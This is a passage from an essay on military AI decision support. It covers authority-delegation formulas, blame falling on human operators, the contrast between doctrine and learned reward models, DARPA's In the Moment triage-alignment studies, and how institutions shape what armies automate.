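With the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate is 0.18, so the machine gains authority. The policy behind the formula requires authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes. But if uncertainty jumped to 1 at the start, the rate would be about 0.02, so the machine would still gain authority. In the simulation, authority eventually fell because trust collapsed. The expected advantage outweighed the harm for only 44 percent of the hour, which failed the model's legal test, so the attack had to wait.

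No people took part, so the result is only weak evidence about real staffs. But the researchers took a decision that officers would normally argue about, how far to let the machine decide, and reduced it to three numbers of their own choosing. Because they published the numbers, anyone can find the gap between the policy and the formula with simple arithmetic, a check that isn't possible for a learned preference.

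### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for cases where people blame someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

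The commander at the river could end up in this position. If the crossing kills families at the ford, an inquiry will find his approval, with his name and the time, but it may find no record of the decision that the reward needed no term for civilians. The Patriot officer whom Army investigators wanted to reprimand in 2003 is a close precedent. An essay in The Cove imagines an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to authorise an AI-assisted strike, without any written doctrine or standard for doing so. The strike goes well, but he spends the next six months wondering what standard he would have been judged by if it had not. The essay concludes that he was lucky and that the next commander might not be.

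Many officers would object that commanders are supposed to take the blame. A ship's captain answers for a grounding even if he was asleep at the time, and navies defend the rule because it makes captains careful. The rule is fair because the captain also trains the watch, writes its orders and can remove an officer he doesn't trust. A commander has similar powers over a planner if he chose it, tested it and could have sent it back. If it was already installed and he cannot ask its trainers anything, he lacks those powers but is still as liable as the captain.

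*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes extending accountability to the training data, the assumptions built into the algorithms and the testing. But it is hard to prove that bad training caused a bad outcome. The US Army War College observes that expert oversight and validation help least when a system produces plans, because nobody can know in advance whether a plan is right. A plan may fail even though it was the best available, or succeed despite resting on a false pattern. After a defeat, an investigator might therefore be unable to tell whether the retired officers had taught the planner badly, and would find it much easier to trace the plan's approval.

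### Whether doctrine has always done this

Commanders have for centuries taken guidance from people who were not there. The people who write a doctrinal manual do so years before a river crossing, never see the river, and will not face an inquiry if the crossing fails. Rules of engagement go further and settle in advance when a soldier may shoot. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat them as part of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. If nobody thinks that manuals took judgement away from commanders, a supplier can ask why a reward model trained on feedback from forty veterans would.

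On two of the four questions, the supplier has a good case:

| | Whose judgement | When | On what facts | With what responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Officers the service appoints | Years before | Past wars and exercises | The service publishes it and can withdraw it |
| Standing order | A named commander | Days or months before | The general situation | That commander answers for it |
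| Learned reward | Experts the supplier chooses | Before delivery | Mostly invented scenarios | Whatever the contract says |

Doctrine and learned rewards are both set before an operation and are meant to apply to many situations. They differ in whose judgement they contain and who is responsible for it. An army could remove much of that difference by appointing the experts who give feedback itself and publishing their decisions.

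A trained planner would still differ from a doctrine manual in other ways. Officers read a manual and then work out the plan themselves, so they may notice that the doctrine does not fit. A trained planner applies the preferences it learned in training before anyone in the headquarters has thought about the problem. A commander can depart from the manual simply by giving a different order, but departing from the planner means developing an alternative that the software did not offer, and the staff may be smaller because the software was supposed to do that work.

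People also apply the same manual differently, so they don't all make the same mistakes at once. If ten staffs each misjudge a crossing one time in ten, they will produce about one bad plan between them each time. Ten staffs that approve drafts from one model might have the same average, but if they faced the same conditions, all ten plans would be bad on one occasion in ten and none would be bad on the others. An enemy who found the pattern could create the conditions that make all ten plans bad.

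Unlike a reward model, a manual includes reasons for its advice. A captain may read that bridging equipment belongs near the front because a column halted at a river is an easy target. The captain can tell from that reason that the advice doesn't apply when there is nothing to bridge.

### A test in medical triage

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, has tried to do better on the first question by having a machine copy one particular person. It was designed for decisions on which good experts disagree, whereas ordinary AI development needs "human agreement on the right outcomes", according to Matt Turek, who ran the programme (DARPA, 2022). It worked on triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are more wounded than medics can handle.

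According to DARPA (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology developed ways to measure how people make decisions, Kitware and Parallax built the algorithms, and a separate company, CACI, designed the evaluation.

The measurement begins with short scenarios. In one, a medic faces two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Each scenario tests an attribute, such as how strongly someone puts saving the most lives ahead of treating the worst injured. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, because even someone who usually favours the larger number does not do so every time. They then compared it with the machine's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

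JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the person's distribution, Q is the machine's, and KL is the measure of difference also used in training to keep a language model near its starting behaviour. The result is 0 if the two distributions match and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they do not overlap. If a medic saves the larger number in 80 percent of cases, a machine that does so in 70 percent differs from her by only 0.01, and one that does so in 20 percent differs by 0.28.

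Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how its system imitates a medic. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the system uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. If the target for saving the most lives is 0.8, and two options are rated 0.9 and 0.3, the system picks the first. To imitate a different medic, the engineers change the target. The ratings still depend on other people's work, because the system uses worked examples to produce them. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew the attributes for an early dataset from published research and interviews with triage experts.

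Participants then saw the choices of several anonymous decision-makers, without being told that these were machines. They said how much they trusted each one and whether they would delegate to it.

In the first structured test, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. They then made the scenarios clearer by adding a score for the severity of each injury, and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. People were now more willing to trust and delegate to machines that shared their view on saving the most lives. The researchers did not find the same effect for views on patients' later quality of life. After they rescored the same answers against a larger reference group, alignment on each attribute predicted trust. Changing the scoring after seeing a weak result makes a positive one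 easier to find, so the new result needed testing on other people.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report such a test with 64 military medical personnel, using four different attributes: how much someone favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, favours their own unit, protects their own safety, and leaves a patient to search for others. Alignment again predicted trust, but weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, which means it accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a machine aligned with them and an ordinary one, they chose the aligned machine 85 percent of the time.

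That was exactly the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60 percent. But both choices were machines, so the figure doesn't show how many medics would have preferred a colleague, or their own decision, to either. Perhaps more impressively, the short assessments also predicted what people did in open-ended virtual-reality emergencies, including the order in which they treated patients. The attributes therefore seem to capture something real about how people decide. British medics went through a similar trial in October 2025, but *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published the following March by Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, gave no results.

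A machine that resembles someone may still be a poor substitute for them. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) wanted the alignment score to support "appropriate trust", but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that sensible delegation also depends on what a system can do and how accurately it represents the world. Suppose one machine shares a medic's priorities in 95 percent of cases but reads the injuries correctly in only 70 percent. If it needs both to choose well, and the two are independent, it chooses well about 67 percent of the time. A second machine that shares her priorities in 85 percent of cases and reads injuries correctly in 90 percent chooses well about 77 percent of the time, so she would do better with it even though she might trust the first more.

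A system that copies a person's judgement also copies its faults. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so a machine that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could be reproducing a breach of the law. Tracking requires a system to respond to the reasons people ought to act on, and a close match with one person does not show that it does.

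In the Moment still gives the clearest evidence on the four questions, because it comes close to the ideal answer to the first. The machine can use the medic's own judgement, or that of an expert she would have chosen. But someone measures that judgement beforehand, and the machine applies it to facts she may never see. The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence. It aims at what Kitware calls "human-off-the-loop delegation", and DARPA wants algorithms that people trust to decide independently. The programme could fully preserve how a person decides and, by doing so, remove the person from the decision. A commercial planner falls further short of the ideal answer to the first question, since nobody has measured the judgement of the commander who will use it.

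### What institutions decide

Lindsay took the argument about judgement further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that the institutions around a task (its shared rules, standard data and settled goals) are the main factor in whether a machine can take it over. Ride-hailing companies could automate routes and bills because maps and payments were already standard, but they still needed drivers to handle crowded streets. Military doctrine is also an institution of this kind. It breaks a complicated operation into steps, scripts and templates, which people wrote to help each other and which now make planning easier to automate.

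An army that wants more from its planning software will therefore be tempted to standardise planning. It might fix the criteria for comparing courses of action, because the software needs them as numbers, or stop accepting a whiteboard sketch as a plan. Staff officers would notice the change in command through these rules, regardless of who formally approved the plan.

Lindsay's prediction that military AI would keep disappointing people has held up poorly. Every American combatant command now uses Maven, and language models draft passable mission analyses. His account of what keeps such systems working has held up better. He recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable only because people repair it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships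 by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Operational planning usually leaves time for people to make corrections, so an army can choose to keep staff who can repair the planner's judgement as well as its code. Lindsay argues that talk of one person in "the loop" overlooks this work, because real systems contain many interconnected loops. He expects more automation to make armies depend more on people, but leaves open whether those people will work at the headquarters or at the supplier.

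Suppose two armies buy the same river planner. One keeps its planning staff, lets the commander reset the weights for each operation, and sends corrections back to the supplier with the reasons and the officers' names attached. The other halves its staff because the planner produces drafts in minutes, and it lets the supplier decide what to retrain. A commander approves every plan in both armies, but while the first still employs the captain who strikes out the ford because it rained upstream, the second may have nobody left in its headquarters who knows about the rain.
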